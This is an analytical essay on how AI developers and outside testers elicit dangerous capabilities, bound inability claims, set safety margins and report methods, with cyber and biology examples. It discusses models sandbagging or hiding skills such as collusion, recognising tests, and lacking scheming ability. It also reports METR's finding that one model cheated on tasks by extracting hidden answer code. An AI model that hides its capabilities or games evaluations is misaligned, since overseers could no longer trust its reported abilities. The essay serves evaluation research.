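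*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test on hidden behaviours. An earlier search had found prompts that make one Qwen model claim to have run code it never ran, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on examples of each behaviour while adjusting only 5% of the trainable parameters. The false claims reached 64% of the level that unrestricted training produced, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero. With unrestricted training, the model learned all three and the difference disappeared. The experiment measured the model's tendencies, so it doesn't show that the test would distinguish a hidden skill from a missing one.

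## How much elicitation an inability claim needs

If weak elicitation might explain any failed test, it can seem that no amount of testing could support an inability claim. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) partly supports this worry, concluding that tests can't yet rule out a given harmful capability.

The objection works against a claim that nobody will ever get a model to do something, but safety decisions rarely require a claim that strong. A developer deciding whether to sell access to a model for the next six months needs to know whether the people it worries about could use the model to do serious harm in that time. The developer can therefore make a bounded claim, covering one version of the model, one task, one kind of threat actor, one budget and one period. In the library example, "nobody could get this model to open the spreadsheets" becomes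 "a burglar who can't program, with $1,000 and three weeks, couldn't get the model we sell to open more than one in ten of them before we test again in January". Testers then have to outdo only that burglar, much as in the exception Barnett and Thiergart allow for misuse.

A bounded claim also gives less assurance. This one doesn't cover a burglar who can program, and the developer still has to show that its testers got at least as much out of the model as the burglar described in the claim would.

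### A safety case for hacking

In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI set out how a developer could defend such a claim about hacking. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Operators of nuclear plants and railways already write them. The template splits one broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. Next to the claims it lists "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence. The template is for a hypothetical model, so it contains no test results.

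The main claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer deploys it. Goemans and colleagues divide this risk into known and new kinds of attack. Developers can't test for attacks nobody has imagined, so for new kinds they have to monitor how people use the model, revise the safety case when something changes, and be ready to take the model offline. Goemans and colleagues warn that this plan could fail because harm could spread before the developer notices it, and because companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

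The developer describes the attacker, method and target of each known attack. In the worked example, a "technical non-expert" looks for flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as the water supply, and exploits them. This person might be a data analyst who has no security experience but has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The developer claims the model can't make the analyst as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. Goemans and colleagues would test the easiest attacks first, because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. But governments keep some attack methods secret, so the developer may overlook one.

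The template's substitute tasks, or proxy tasks, are two sets of hacking puzzles, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. To choose a pass mark, the developer needs to know how well real non-experts and apprentices do on the same puzzles without the model, but volunteers in an experiment may not try as hard as criminals. Goemans and colleagues also worry that evaluators under commercial pressure will choose puzzles the model does badly on, and that scoring the skills separately may hide what they can achieve together.

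The developer then runs the tests, has someone independent check the results for errors, and claims that the low score does not come from under-elicitation. Goemans and colleagues consider two ways this elicitation claim could be false. Testers may have made less effort than the threat actor foreseeably would, or the model may have sandbagged. Limited effort may be enough when the threat actor is the data analyst, but when it is a state that spends between $10 million and $1 billion on an operation, testers need the best known prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning.

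To support the elicitation claim, the developer can give independent reviewers a record of the whole process, with transcripts, to check. It can also show that it followed outside guidelines, fine-tuned the model, and watched public leaderboards for new techniques. But people who discover a better technique may keep it secret, and a state may have a private collection of software flaws that makes better training data than anything the evaluators have. Fine-tuning on human solutions can also fail when the model would succeed with a different strategy the evaluators hadn't considered. Goemans and colleagues suggest conservative thresholds to protect against secret techniques and private data. They leave unsupported the assumption that weak effort and sandbagging are the only important causes of under-elicitation.

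The template treats each claim as either true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions attach probabilities. Suppose the argument needs five claims to hold: that the developer chose the right attackers, the right tasks and the right pass mark, ran the tests correctly, and elicited the model well enough. If the claims are independent and a reader gives each a 90% chance of being true, the whole argument has a 59% chance of holding (0.9⁵). If the developer withholds its elicitation method and the reader can give the last claim only a 50% chance, the figure drops to 33%. The model may still be harmless even if the argument fails, but at 33% the argument gives little reason to think so.

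Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that a model lacked the abilities it would need for scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developer doesn't share. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) held the case to the standard of a real deployment decision, although DeepMind may have written it mainly as research. The reviewers found a vague main claim, no proof that the model hadn't sandbagged, and so many open doubts that they couldn't assess the remaining risk. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a later case that reused parts of the first. One of its unresolved doubts, rated "High", is that scaffolding, tools, memory and accumulated context might give a model a capacity for stealth that it lacked in testing. Many of the doubts would defeat a case that relied on inability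 alone, but they weaken the later case less because it relies mainly on safeguards.

### Attackers and unexpected inputs

A claim about scheming is harder to bound than a claim about the data analyst because there is no outside attacker whose skill and budget testers could match. Redwood Research therefore distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. "Human-bounding" elicitation puts an upper limit on what people could get from a model through prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation does the same for what the model might do when something it encounters in use triggers dangerous behaviour that never appeared in tests.

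A reader can judge a human bound by comparing the testers' labour and skills with the attackers'. In Redwood's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might misuse the model and is probably more skilled. The terrorists can use scaffolds and training methods that hobbyists publish, but so can the contractors. This reasoning holds only while the model and the available methods stay the same. It fails if the developer releases the weights and methods keep improving, because no team can stand in for every machine-learning researcher in the world.

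To bound how a model might unexpectedly behave, testers need a pessimistic stand-in for it, which they can create by training the model to do dangerous tasks as well as it can. Suppose a developer collects ten such tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. The model does badly on one of the test tasks, collusion (secretly cooperating with another model). Redwood points out that the model may have held back on that task alone, since collusion would be an especially useful skill to hide, and that training on five other tasks might not change this. Including collusion in the training could remove the problem, but it might also teach the model a skill it didn't have.

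The training examples can also lead evaluators to underestimate a model's ability. On METR's AI research tasks, models checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so a model trained to copy the experts might do worse than one left to its own methods. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem, but a model could hide a skill by not trying the methods that work. Redwood also worries that developers may be unable to train for skills that appear only over long periods, such as learning on the job for a month.

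If a model hides its abilities on a few tasks, its scores on them may look suspiciously low beside its other scores. If it does so on many tasks, ordinary training will probably remove the habit. Redwood thought the models of the time weren't capable of such targeted sandbagging, and in 2024 Goemans and colleagues had called it very unlikely. Those judgements are too old to support a claim about a model released now. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advised evaluators to report any sign that a model recognised a test, and warned that a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

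If the elicitation method is withheld, a reader can't tell which limit on the model's capability a failed test supports. Good prompting of a model that doesn't refuse may be enough to support a claim about what amateurs could do with it. A claim about what the model might do by itself usually also requires training the model on tasks similar to the dangerous one, or separate evidence that it isn't holding back.

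### When testers can stop

In 2025, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind acknowledged that there is "no clear boundary about how much elicitation should be done", because testers can always find some way to improve a score. They considered requiring testers to put in more effort than the threat actor, adjusted for the quality of the effort. They rejected this rule because they thought it was probably too conservative and would take time better spent on other safety work. They left open how much elicitation is enough.

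Whether the rule is too conservative depends on the attacker. A company that trains frontier models can cheaply outdo a data analyst with $1,000 but may be unable to outdo a state with a billion-dollar budget. Even so, if testers make less effort than the attacker, their failure doesn't show that the attacker would fail, and the developer has to compensate by treating a lower score as dangerous.

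Goemans and colleagues offer a more practical stopping rule. Testers keep revising the prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning until they see no more failures caused by the set-up and further work brings little improvement. Ideally, they also know of no other approach that would predictably bring a large gain before they stop. This condition matters because one technique can stop improving results while another remains untried. Suppose a tester rewrites the library prompt three times and the score rises from 10% to 24%, then 28%, then 29%. The tester has nearly reached the limit of what prompts can do, but it is much too early to stop if the model still has no command line.

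The International Network's guidance has no rule for when to stop eliciting, and the relevant level of elicitation it calls for needn't be the model's maximum. It is more useful on records, where it advises evaluators to write down every change they made, why they made it and how it affected the results, including settings they tried and discarded. A reader could then see whether the score had stopped rising and which techniques remained untried. From the final score alone, a reader can't tell whether the testers ran out of ideas or time. The guidance covers automated question-and-answer tests but not tests of agents, so it doesn't settle what to record for a long hacking task. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results.

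### How large a safety margin has to be

A developer can allow for imperfect elicitation by acting when a model reaches a score well below the dangerous level. The distance between the two is the safety margin. Suppose a model that opens 50% of the spreadsheets would be dangerous, and the developer has measured how much better an earlier model did with an attacker's methods than with the developer's own. The developer can use that gap to set a threshold for the new model in three simple ways, by subtracting the gap in percentage points from 50%, dividing 50% by the ratio of the earlier model's two scores, or dividing the odds of success at 50% by the ratio of the earlier model's two odds.

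The table uses the gaps from two comparisons described earlier, one between light and heavy elicitation on a software benchmark and one involving the new scaffold that Barnett and Thiergart cite.

| Measured gap | Threshold by subtracting points | Threshold by dividing scores | Threshold by dividing odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 33% to 62.2% | 21% | 27% | 23% |
| From 5% to 71% | None (below zero) | 3.5% | 2.1% |

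For the smaller gap, all three methods put the threshold at roughly half the dangerous level or a little less. For the larger gap, subtraction puts it below zero, which is impossible, and the other two methods put it so low that a harmless model could score almost nothing without exceeding it. Dividing the odds is the safest general choice because it can't produce a score below zero or above 100%, though a new model may not respond to better elicitation as the old one did.

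Shah and colleagues mention an even larger gap, found by Glazunov and Brand (2024), who raised scores on a hacking benchmark by up to 20 times with techniques that included giving the model tools and having it reason step by step. Dividing 50% by 20 gives a threshold of 2.5%. By the rule of three, a model would have to fail all of about 120 independent tasks before a developer could be 95% confident that its true score was below that threshold. The library's fifty spreadsheets would be too few even if the model opened none of them.

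The margin has to cover only the methods that attackers might use and the testers didn't. Suppose two developers each report that a model scored 10%, and a score of 50% would be dangerous. The first developer tested a bare model, and attackers could raise its score above 50%, so the claim fails. The second had already used tools and step-by-step reasoning, and attackers could only double the score to 20%, so the claim holds. A reader who doesn't know which methods each developer used can't tell which claim holds, even if both publish their scores, thresholds and margins.

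A small test also needs a margin for chance. If a model opens two of the ten held-back spreadsheets, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 3% to 56%. That range includes the dangerous level even before the developer adds a margin for better elicitation. With 20 successes in 100, the interval would be about 13% to 29%.

Developers also use safety margins measured in model progress. Shah and colleagues describe buffers in months, or in "effective compute", a measure of training that counts better algorithms as extra computing power. The developer chooses test results that a model should reach that far before the dangerous level, which leaves time to prepare safeguards before the next test. Missed elicitation gains can use up this buffer. The research that AISI cites equates such gains with five to twenty times more training compute. If effective compute grew tenfold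 a year, missing a gain of that size would put the developer's estimate eight to sixteen months behind, which is longer than a six-month buffer.

A margin large enough to put the threshold at 2.5% would impose safeguards and delays on many harmless models. Better elicitation lets a developer use a smaller margin with the same confidence, so the developer has a commercial reason to test thoroughly.

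### Claims that expire

Better elicitation methods keep appearing after a model is on sale. *Safety Cases* (2024) therefore includes a separate claim that the model will stay unable to do the tested tasks throughout the "deployment window", the period the safety case covers. Redwood suggests dividing a long deployment into short periods and repeating the tests in each with the latest scaffolds and training methods. If the model that opened 10% of the spreadsheets in July opens 45% with a scaffold published in December, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model. This works only while the weights are secure on the developer's own servers.

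A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, so it can't limit its inability claim to a fixed period. The claim has to cover every elicitation method that anyone invents for as long as copies exist. Goemans and colleagues say that a safety case for such a model needs more foresight. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, for example, it assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars to spend in 2025, but the same money may buy much better elicitation in a few years. Theft of the weights creates the same problem for a model that the developer meant to keep on its servers.

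Readers can check an old claim against new methods only if they know which methods the developer used. If the developer disclosed that it had used a similar scaffold in July, the December scaffold may not change the result much. If it disclosed nothing, readers have to wait for the developer to repeat the test, and may not learn whether it has.

### How developers' frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, graded twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria. One criterion was whether the company justified its claim that its elicitation was as thorough as that of potential threat actors. For a full score, the company had to give reasons to think its methods would elicit at least as much capability as those actors could, with details such as the computing power used for fine-tuning. Two related criteria covered how often the company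 would repeat its tests and how it would allow for later improvements in elicitation, for example with a safety margin.

| Developer | Elicitation matches threat actors | Schedule for repeating tests | Allowance for later improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| G42 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 10% | 25% |
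| Meta | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Magic | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI did best on matching threat actors because it described several elicitation strategies in detail, but it scored zero for a testing schedule. Anthropic and Microsoft recognised the need to match realistic attackers and listed some methods, but gave no quantities. Microsoft promised to retest at least every six months, and Anthropic tied its schedule to both time and growth in training. Naver promised to test every three months or after a sixfold rise in performance, but it said nothing about matching threat actors, so its frequent tests could still be weak.

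The researchers graded written commitments, and checked whether a commitment existed more than whether it was good. A company may elicit its models well in private despite a grade of zero, or break the promises that earned it a high grade. Anthropic's grades are for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. A framework also describes a company's plans for all its models. To judge whether OpenAI matched a capable attacker when it placed GPT-5.6 Sol below the Critical level, a reader would need to know which tools, budget and training the testers used on Sol.

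## What published reports say about their elicitation

SaferAI graded what developers promise to do for all their models. Readers have to consult the model report to learn how a developer tested a particular model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such a report should contain.

STREAM is a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. Its designers, most of them at research non-profits, consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit. The checklist grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full credit for a clear account of a poor test, though readers could at least see that the test was poor.

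### What STREAM asks for

Three of the criteria are about elicitation.

| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the developer tested, which safeguards each had, and whether any was the version it released | If it tested only other versions, an estimate of how their abilities differ from those of the released one |
| Safeguards | Which safeguards were on, and whether testers tried to get around them | How hard they tried, or why they didn't, and how far refusals affected the result |
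| Elicitation methods | A list covering prompts, the way of sampling answers, tools, scaffold and any fine-tuning | The same in detail, with the fine-tuning data, how testers designed the prompts, examples if possible, limits on time or tokens, and sampling settings |

In the library example, a developer could meet the minimum for elicitation methods in two sentences. It would report that it asked the model to list the names and dates in the notes before guessing, gave it a command line and a simple scaffold, kept the best of ten attempts, and did no fine-tuning. For full credit, it would also report how many prompts it tried, how it chose among them, the limit of two million tokens per file, and the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. If some of these details are too sensitive to publish, the developer can provide an attestation instead under STREAM.

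McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample passages for an imaginary developer. In one, the developer reports that its staff spent 240 hours over six weeks trying to get around the model's safeguards. A reader could compare that figure with the time a threat actor might spend, without learning the methods used.

STREAM also asks whether the developer ran ablations or tested the model under other conditions. In the sample passage, the imaginary model scores 47.3% with the standard set-up and 52.6% with a better scaffold. With the better scaffold, a larger budget and the best of five answers, it scores 63.7%. A reader who saw only the first figure wouldn't know that the model could easily score 16 points higher. But the last step changes both the budget and the way of choosing answers, so readers can't tell which of them helped.

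To support an inability claim, the developer should also state which results would show that the model has or lacks the dangerous capability, and what evidence would have changed its overall conclusion. STREAM calls the second requirement a "falsification" condition. A developer meets it by writing "we would have considered the model dangerous if it had opened half the spreadsheets", but not by writing "overall, the results did not concern us".

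Unlike Kaur's template, the STREAM checklist has no item for a positive control or a measured detection rate. A reader of a perfect STREAM report would therefore know what the testers did, but would still have to estimate how often such testing finds a capability that the model has. The checklist also doesn't focus on the conditions testers worked under. Staufer and colleagues proposed "Audit Cards" for that in 2025. McCaslin and colleagues describe these cards as recording limits on the testers' resources, such as computing and access to data, and any independent review of the work.

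### Three model reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, by three of STREAM's designers, applies the checklist to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies hadn't had a chance to follow it. The reports were among the most detailed of their time. Some other companies had published no report for their main model, or too little about biology for a useful comparison. Meta, for instance, said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber threats but didn't share the results.

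The analysts scored every criterion for every test as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. A criterion counted as partly satisfied only if the minimum requirement was met in full. For most tests, two analysts scored separately and noted the passages that supported their scores, then all three met to settle disagreements, usually by consensus and occasionally by majority vote. Only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini report. The analysts then sent each company's safety team its scores, invited objections, and considered them before finalizing the scores.

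At most 23 criteria could apply to any one test, because some exclude each other, such as human and automatic grading. Across the reports, eight of these criteria were each fully met for at least one test, and another eight were each partly met for at least one. Individual tests met far fewer. Counting criteria met at least in part, OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for one with long written answers. Anthropic's best test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's best met 5 of 19.

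None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria, including those on elicitation methods and falsification. Under the scoring rules, this means no test in any of the three reports came with even the complete basic list of prompts, sampling, tools and scaffold. The reports did contain scattered information about elicitation, and the analysts quote OpenAI's warning in the o3 report that evaluations "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities". But OpenAI didn't give readers enough detail to estimate how far the real ability might exceed that bound.

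Anthropic came closest to stating what results would falsify its conclusion, since it published thresholds for many of its individual tests. It didn't explain how the results would combine, so a reader couldn't work out how many scores above their thresholds would have changed the conclusion. OpenAI also had thresholds of this kind, but used them internally.

Three reports from one season are a small sample, and the analysts accept that others could score them differently. In 2025, they had the impression that reports had been getting more detailed.

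### High scores and reassuring conclusions

Without a stated pass mark, a developer can reach the same conclusion from almost any score. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry. It published the model's results on six multiple-choice tests, but compared them only with those of earlier Gemini models. The analysts added human experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison is slightly unfair to the experts, who took a harder version of the test. Even so, readers would probably have found the conclusion less reassuring if Google DeepMind had included the experts' scores.

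OpenAI published four biology results for o3. The model matched or beat human experts on three, and OpenAI noted that the fourth test was close to saturation. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but hadn't crossed its danger threshold. It didn't say what score would have crossed it. OpenAI also claimed that its models lacked dangerous hacking ability, partly because they didn't do well enough on professional-level challenges. One of its systems, Deep Research, had solved 70% of these without internet access, and OpenAI hadn't published how many would be enough.

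Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller of its two Claude 4 models, was below its threshold for biological weapons. Its reported tests included a set of biology research questions. Anthropic had said that the previous model's results on these questions were saturated, and therefore no longer a valid way to rule out danger, but it didn't repeat that warning for Claude 4.

Hidden elicitation makes such conclusions even harder to accept. If a model already scores as well as experts with an unknown set-up, a better one would raise its score further. The details that reports did disclose were sometimes discouraging. Anthropic had explained why it planned to give its models ten attempts at AI research tasks, but then gave them one. METR also got a much higher score for Claude Sonnet 3.6 than Anthropic did. For most tests, outsiders had no second score to compare, so they couldn't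 tell whether the elicitation was good.

### Why "custom fine-tuning" says so little

In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler argued that companies should fine-tune special versions of each model to be as good as possible at one dangerous task, such as designing a new bioweapon, and test those versions. Otherwise, he argued, they would underestimate the risk. Only OpenAI had committed to doing this, and after reviewing its public reports Adler couldn't tell whether it was keeping the commitment.

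He couldn't tell partly because developers describe their training so briefly. McCaslin and colleagues cite Adler's point that the phrase "custom fine-tuning" is much less informative than a description of the data and method. The phrase could refer to training on a thousand correct solutions that virologists wrote for closely related problems, which would be a serious attempt to find the model's limit. It could equally refer to training on a few hundred textbook questions, or to the kind of training against refusals that recovered nothing in the AISI contest. A reader who can't tell which the developer used should assume something closer to the weaker versions, unless the developer has a record of doing better.

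In a comment on Adler's article, someone who had helped start this kind of testing in 2022 recalled warning that it would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of it. Colleagues had agreed and expected to incorporate fine-tuning eventually. Almost three years later, the commenter was surprised that it still wasn't the norm.

OpenAI's gpt-oss study of August 2025 is close to what Adler asked for, but it covers a model whose weights OpenAI was about to release. The study doesn't show how OpenAI fine-tunes the models it keeps on its own servers.

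### Audits of evaluation reports at large

Poor reporting is also common in evaluations of other capabilities. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They built a tool that gathers what is known about each result on one page and flags what is missing. The tool's plain-language version may show a warning that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model.

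Reuel and colleagues checked whether each result was reported with a few settings needed to rerun the test. For ordinary tests, these were the temperature and the maximum number of tokens. For tests in which the model works through many steps with tools, they also looked for the evaluation's plan and limits. At least one setting was missing from 96.5% of the results, and the token limit was missing from 95.6%. The plan and limits were missing from all the results of multi-step tests. These requirements are light, since a result could meet them without describing its prompts or fine-tuning.

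For the 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers gave none of the basic settings and outsiders gave 16.6% of them on average. Two organisations rarely publish results for the same model and benchmark. Reuel and colleagues could compare organisations directly on 181 sets of scores, and 94 of these differed by more than their threshold of 5%. Some of those differences must be due to chance, which the threshold doesn't account for, but without the settings a reader can't tell chance from better elicitation.

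The figures may exaggerate the problem. Reuel and colleagues drew on leaderboards, testing software and volunteers' contributions, so a setting that a developer mentioned only in a long report might count as missing. The benchmarks are also mostly general. Many dangerous-capability tests are private and probably aren't in the collection.

For an audit of academic papers, Gringras and Salahshoor searched 112,303 records and found 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education or science. The typical paper used a model well behind the best one available at the time. On an index of general capability, the gap was about 1.3 times as large as the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it is growing. Among papers whose full text they could examine, only 18.4% gave the date of the test.

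About half of the abstracts (52.5%) nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor describe an invented but typical case. Researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, on medical cases with no reasoning mode, tools or web search. The model does badly, and they conclude that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A doctor who reads only the abstract cannot tell that the result applies to such a weak set-up.

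Small weaknesses in a test's set-up can add up to a large one. If each of nine choices, such as the model, the prompt and the tools, preserves 95% of what the best available system could do, and the losses are independent, the test shows only 63% of it (0.95⁹). At 90% each, it shows 39%. These figures are only illustrations, because real losses aren't independent. A good scaffold, for example, can make up for a poor prompt. Gringras and Salahshoor also caution that how far a set-up falls short of the frontier doesn't measure how wrong its findings are. They didn't repeat any of the tests, and some of the negative findings may hold for the best models too.

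It is unclear whether developers' reports are improving. Gringras and Salahshoor cite the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 to 40 between its two latest editions. The index covers far more than safety tests, so the average could have fallen even if reporting on safety tests was improving, as it seemed to be in 2025.

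### An inability claim from September 2026

The firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI. In a recent published assessment, it concluded that attackers could use Astra to do real harm, because the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets. But Irregular added that the capabilities it had observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Many readers will trust this claim more because it comes from an outside tester and not the developer.

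The claim is carefully worded and covers only what Irregular observed, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that Astra can't break into well-defended systems. To judge how well the claim supports that conclusion, the reader has to examine each part of the elicitation.

- **Refusals.** The claim doesn't specify which version of Astra failed. This matters because OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and to be more cautious with users it has flagged as a possible high risk.
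- **Prompts.** The claim gives no indication of what Irregular asked the model to do, or how many versions of the request it tried.
- **Tools and scaffold.** Here a reader can find some help elsewhere. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the firm reports the success rate of whichever scaffold performed best. If it did the same for Astra, one badly chosen scaffold is unlikely to explain the failure.
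- **Inference budget and attempts.** The claim includes no limit on tokens, time or money, and no number of attempts.
- **Fine-tuning.** The claim doesn't mention any.

The claim also does not define "fully hardened" or give the number of such targets. Failing against two would be much weaker evidence than failing against fifty.

Irregular's other results for Astra give a partial check on the set-up. The model succeeded in every simulated network attack and every exercise in finding and exploiting flaws, so its tools evidently worked. It scored 52% on evasion (avoiding detection), almost the same as Sol's 51%. If the hardened targets required stealth, Astra could have failed at that step, and a tester trying to find its limit would work on evasion first.

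A reader can conclude that Irregular, a specialist firm working with OpenAI, didn't get Astra through these defences, and that a less skilled group with similar access would probably have struggled too. The claim doesn't justify much more. Suppose the reader initially saw a 50% chance that Astra could do it. If Irregular's procedure had a 90% chance of revealing the ability if Astra had it, the failed attempt would lower the reader's estimate to 9%. If that chance was only 30%, the estimate would still be 41%, and the reader can't tell from the claim which figure is closer. OpenAI didn't treat hardened targets as beyond Astra's reach. By September 1 it had already rated the model Critical, a level it defines partly by the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

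### The British test three months later

In December 2026, AISI published the test described earlier, in which Astra broke into a hardened simulated network called Zero Energy. The institute had spent five months building the network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute worked with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs that finished, and a fault in the computing equipment cut short a twelfth. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on all 12 of its runs.

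The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because Irregular's targets may have been harder and AISI's network was a simulation with nobody defending it. But a reader who took the September claim as a limit on Astra's ability would have been wrong about at least one kind of hardened target.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure in the same test is a null result, and it fits OpenAI's decision to rate Sol High rather than Critical. AISI disclosed several conditions of the test, which Thesis9 summarises, so readers can work out how each one affects what Sol's failure means.

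| Condition | What it does to Sol's null result |
|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards were off | Strengthens it, because the safeguards can't explain the failure |
| A set-up error gave the models extra access at the start | Strengthens it, because Sol failed even with an advantage |
| No security team was watching or responding | Strengthens it, because real defenders would make the task harder |
| The models had no internet access | Weakens it, because a real attacker could look things up and download tools |
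| The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users | Unclear, because there were fewer ways in but also less to search |
| More time, more tokens or different prompts might have helped | Weakens it, by an unknown amount |

The set-up error shows why such details are worth publishing. It makes the Astra results slightly less impressive, because the models started with a foothold in the network, though without any passwords. It also makes Sol's failure more convincing. Neither effect would have been clear from the scores alone. In the next version, AISI plans to use separate starting points outside and inside the network.

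The last row of the table is the most important for an inability claim. Constantin reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. If Sol's runs ended after a day, a slower model might simply have run out of time. The number of runs also matters. If AISI gave Sol twelve runs, as it did the Astra models, and all of them failed, that result would still be compatible with a success rate of up to about 22% per run, even if the runs were independent. That rate might be high enough for an intruder who can afford several attempts.

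AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and has been similarly open about weaker tests. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, AISI warned that its July 2026 tests may slightly underestimate open-weight models because it hadn't tuned its set-up for them. With its results for "The Last Ones" in those tests, AISI also published the token limit (100 million per run) and the usual number of runs (ten). Readers can at least compare these figures with what an attacker could afford.

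Outside testers can also disclose how much help they had from the developer. In its June summary of tests on Sol, METR (2026) lists what OpenAI provided, including the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, access to the model's unedited reasoning, and a guide to setting up Codex. Readers can therefore rule out some common causes of under-elicitation. METR also states that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

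METR began measuring Sol's time horizon on software tasks, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. Sol exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model METR had run in the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR thinks a scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. Another tester who used different prompts, or scored such runs differently, could therefore report a noticeably different ability for the same model.

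## Why methods are withheld and what can be published in their place

Testers have good reasons to keep some parts of their elicitation secret, but those reasons don't apply to everything that model reports leave out. An attacker could reuse Irregular's prompts and scaffold, for example, but Irregular could have reported how many hardened targets withstood GPT-6 Astra without helping anyone attack them.

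### The case for secrecy

A method that brings out a dangerous ability for a tester may do the same for a criminal. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) warned in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that prompts, fine-tuning data and inventive ways of setting a task could help someone get dangerous abilities out of similar models. They urged particular caution with techniques that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to develop. A criminal could think of an obvious prompt without help, but a published scaffold that took three engineers six months to build would save him a year and a half of skilled work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats some research on dangerous-capability tests as an area of mutual interest, but notes that methods for eliciting more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share.

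Publication can also draw attention to a threat. A report that a model nearly completed a step towards making a pathogen might give someone the idea of trying, and the method would show how few resources the testers needed to get that far. Shevlane and colleagues repeat a remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. They worry that published results could encourage investment in new weapons programmes.

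Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold methods. A scaffold that gets better answers about viruses may also get better answers about tax law, which customers pay for. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes how this affects even invited evaluators. A developer that puts security first might give them only the model's standing instructions and its permissions, tools and scaffolds, while one that puts accurate testing first might add the scaffold's architecture and examples of the fine-tuning data. A leak of those additions would expose valuable intellectual property and details that attackers could exploit.

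Rivals can benefit just from hearing about progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites OpenAI's account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Shevlane and colleagues feared that if companies learned of a competitor's strong test results before release, they might rush out their own models and spend less time on safety.

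Publishing a method can also spoil later tests. A developer that knows an outside tester's exact set-up could train its model to look harmless in it, which Shevlane and colleagues compare to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. This is a good reason for AISI to guard its methods, but a weak one for a developer that tests its own models, because that developer already knows the methods.

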